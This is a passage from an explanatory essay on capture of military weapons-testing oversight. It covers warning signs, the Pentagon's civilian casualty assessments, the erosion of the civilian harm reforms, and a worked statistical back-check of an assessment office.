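A sensible compromise is for an adverse finding to stop the system unless a named minister overrides it in writing. In wartime the minister could issue an override within hours, for 30 days at a time. Unlike plain advice, this arrangement stops the system by default, so somebody has to take responsibility for using it. An absolute block should cover only a short list of cases, such as a weapon that has never had a legal review or one that its operator can't switch off.

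### Signs of capture and their innocent explanations

Capture usually develops over years, so the overseer should track the same few figures from the start and give them to an outside body, such as the national auditor. Each warning sign below can also have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer adverse findings | Suppliers have learned to build safer systems | Have a second team reassess a random sample of cleared cases |
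| Longer delays | The cases are harder, or there are more of them | Compare the delay for favourable and adverse findings |
| Vacancies | Specialists earn more elsewhere, or the whole government has stopped hiring | Compare the vacancy rate with that of the offices that build and buy systems |
| Narrower scope | The office is concentrating on the most dangerous systems | Ask who proposed dropping each system, and how dangerous it was |
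| Overrides without reasons | The reasons exist but are secret | Have a cleared legislator or auditor look for them in the file |

Comparing how long favourable and adverse findings take to publish is an easy and useful check for capture. If favourable findings come out in 20 days and adverse ones in 200, a heavy workload can't be the whole explanation. Adverse findings legitimately take somewhat longer because the assessed party needs time to reply.

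An overseer may also stop collecting the figures. This can save money, but without the figures no one can tell whether any of the innocent explanations is true.

### The civilian casualty files

In December 2021, outsiders got an unusually full view of how a military assesses itself. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) described the Pentagon's confidential assessments of about 1,300 reports that American-led air strikes had killed or injured civilians. The assessments covered Iraq and Syria from September 2014 to January 2018. The Pentagon released the 5,400 pages of assessments only after a lawsuit, according to *Reporters Committee FOIA litigation fuels Pulitzer Prize-winning New York Times investigation* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press).

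The military had judged about one report in six to be credible. None of the assessments included a finding of wrongdoing. Investigators had visited the site in only one case.

Reporters visited more than 100 sites. In July 2016, American forces bombed what they took for Islamic State positions near the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar and reported killing 85 fighters. They had hit houses where families were sheltering, and Khan found that more than 120 villagers had died. In a strike on Ramadi, Iraq, observers saw a man dragging an "unknown heavy object", which the military's own review later found was a child, according to The Press Democrat's *Hidden Pentagon records reveal patterns of failure in deadly airstrikes*.

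Outside counts of civilian deaths are far higher than the official one. Airwars estimates that the American-led coalition's campaign against Islamic State killed at least 8,000 civilians, while the coalition acknowledged about 1,400. Airwars relies largely on local reports and can't see the military's strike records, so it may attribute some deaths to the wrong air force where several were bombing. But even if the true figure were 4,000, half of Airwars's minimum, the official count would include only about a third of the deaths.

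Khan and a sociologist had earlier used a different method in northern Iraq, one that also finds unreported deaths. They investigated 103 air strikes in a sample area, whether or not anyone had reported casualties. One strike in five had killed a civilian, 31 times the rate the Pentagon claimed, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

A low share of reports judged credible isn't suspicious by itself, because some reports are vague and others concern places where the coalition dropped no bombs. But an assessor who relies mainly on the military's own video and logs will reject many true reports too. If the video didn't show a family before the strike, reviewing it afterwards won't reveal them. Capture could lead assessors to work this way, but so could haste or habit. New America's *The Civilian Casualty Files* (2021) reports that military officials admitted they had never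 analysed the assessments together to look for patterns. Doing so might have exposed the problem years earlier, whatever its cause.

### The reforms and their decline

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to prevent, record and respond to civilian harm. According to ProPublica, the Pentagon assigned about 200 people to the work, including roughly 30 at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which later worked on the no-strike lists. Each combatant command received specialists to advise its commanders, and Congress wrote the centre into law.

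The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) assessed the results in a report dated 13 May. The work had been largely on schedule until 2025, when most of it stopped. According to Just Security's summary of the report, the steering committee no longer met and the commands had "largely divested" their specialists. The Intercept (2026) reported in July that the centre had shrunk from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year.

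The Pentagon also stopped paying for a database of civilian harm. On the day the inspector general's report came out, the American commander in charge of the Iran war dismissed reports of civilian casualties and said the military had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The Intercept (2026) pointed out in May that the database could have helped corroborate them.

The innocent explanation is that a new administration was cutting staff across the government and had other priorities. According to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*, the administration asked Congress in May 2025 to repeal the legal requirements. That was the proper way to end the programme, but Congress did not repeal them and the cuts went ahead. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that the inspector general had warned that the Pentagon might be breaking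 the law. The centre still formally exists, with less than a quarter of its former staff.

The Pentagon is developing an AI assistant to speed up casualty assessments, according to The Intercept. This could help with a backlog, but if the assistant uses only the military's own records, it will repeat past mistakes more quickly.

### A worked back-check

Suppose a test office assesses 120 systems a year. It made 24 adverse findings last year and 6 this year, so the rate fell from 20 per cent to 5. To see whether chance could explain the fall, start by assuming that nothing changed. The best estimate of the rate is then 30 out of 240, or 12.5 per cent, and the typical chance difference between the two years (the standard error) is

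√(0.125 × 0.875 × (1/120 + 1/120)) ≈ 0.043.

The actual difference is 0.15, so

z = 0.15 ÷ 0.043 ≈ 3.5.

A gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 2,000 times, so something almost certainly changed. But suppliers may simply be building safer systems now.

A back-check, the method that worked on pollution auditors in Gujarat, can help show whether the assessors have been captured. The national auditor picks 30 of this year's 114 cleared cases at random and gives them to a second team, which doesn't know the original results. The second team overturns 6 of the 30 clearances.

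The office therefore wrongly cleared an estimated 20 per cent of the cases it passed. The estimate is rough because it is based on only 30 cases, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 8 to 39 per cent. Across all 114 systems the office passed, that means about 23 were wrongly cleared, and plausibly anywhere from 9 to 44. Adding the 6 that the office caught gives about 29 systems that should have failed, compared with the 24 it failed last year. Even at the low end, the total would be 15, more than twice the 6 the office reported.

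The back-check doesn't prove that the office has become lenient and the systems are no safer, because the office may have been just as lenient last year. If it wrongly cleared 20 per cent of the 96 systems it passed then, about 43 should have failed that year, and the systems have since improved.

The auditor should therefore back-check last year's cases too, and use a larger sample. If the second team overturned 1 of 30 cases from last year and 6 of 30 from this year, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. If it overturned 2 of 60 and 12 of 60, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in 100.

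The second team may also just be stricter. To test this, the auditor can mix the 6 adverse cases with the cleared ones, unlabelled. If the team overturns several of the adverse findings as well, the office is probably inconsistent, and better training may be enough. If it confirms all 6, the office's errors seem to favour fielding, though 6 cases are too few to be sure.

A back-check also can't show that anyone meant to distort the results. To judge that, the auditor has to look at what the overturned cases have in common, such as the same supplier, the same assessor or a pass mark that someone changed late. Meanwhile, the office should suspend or restrict those 6 systems until it settles the disagreement, and the second team should check the 84 cleared cases that it hasn't yet seen.
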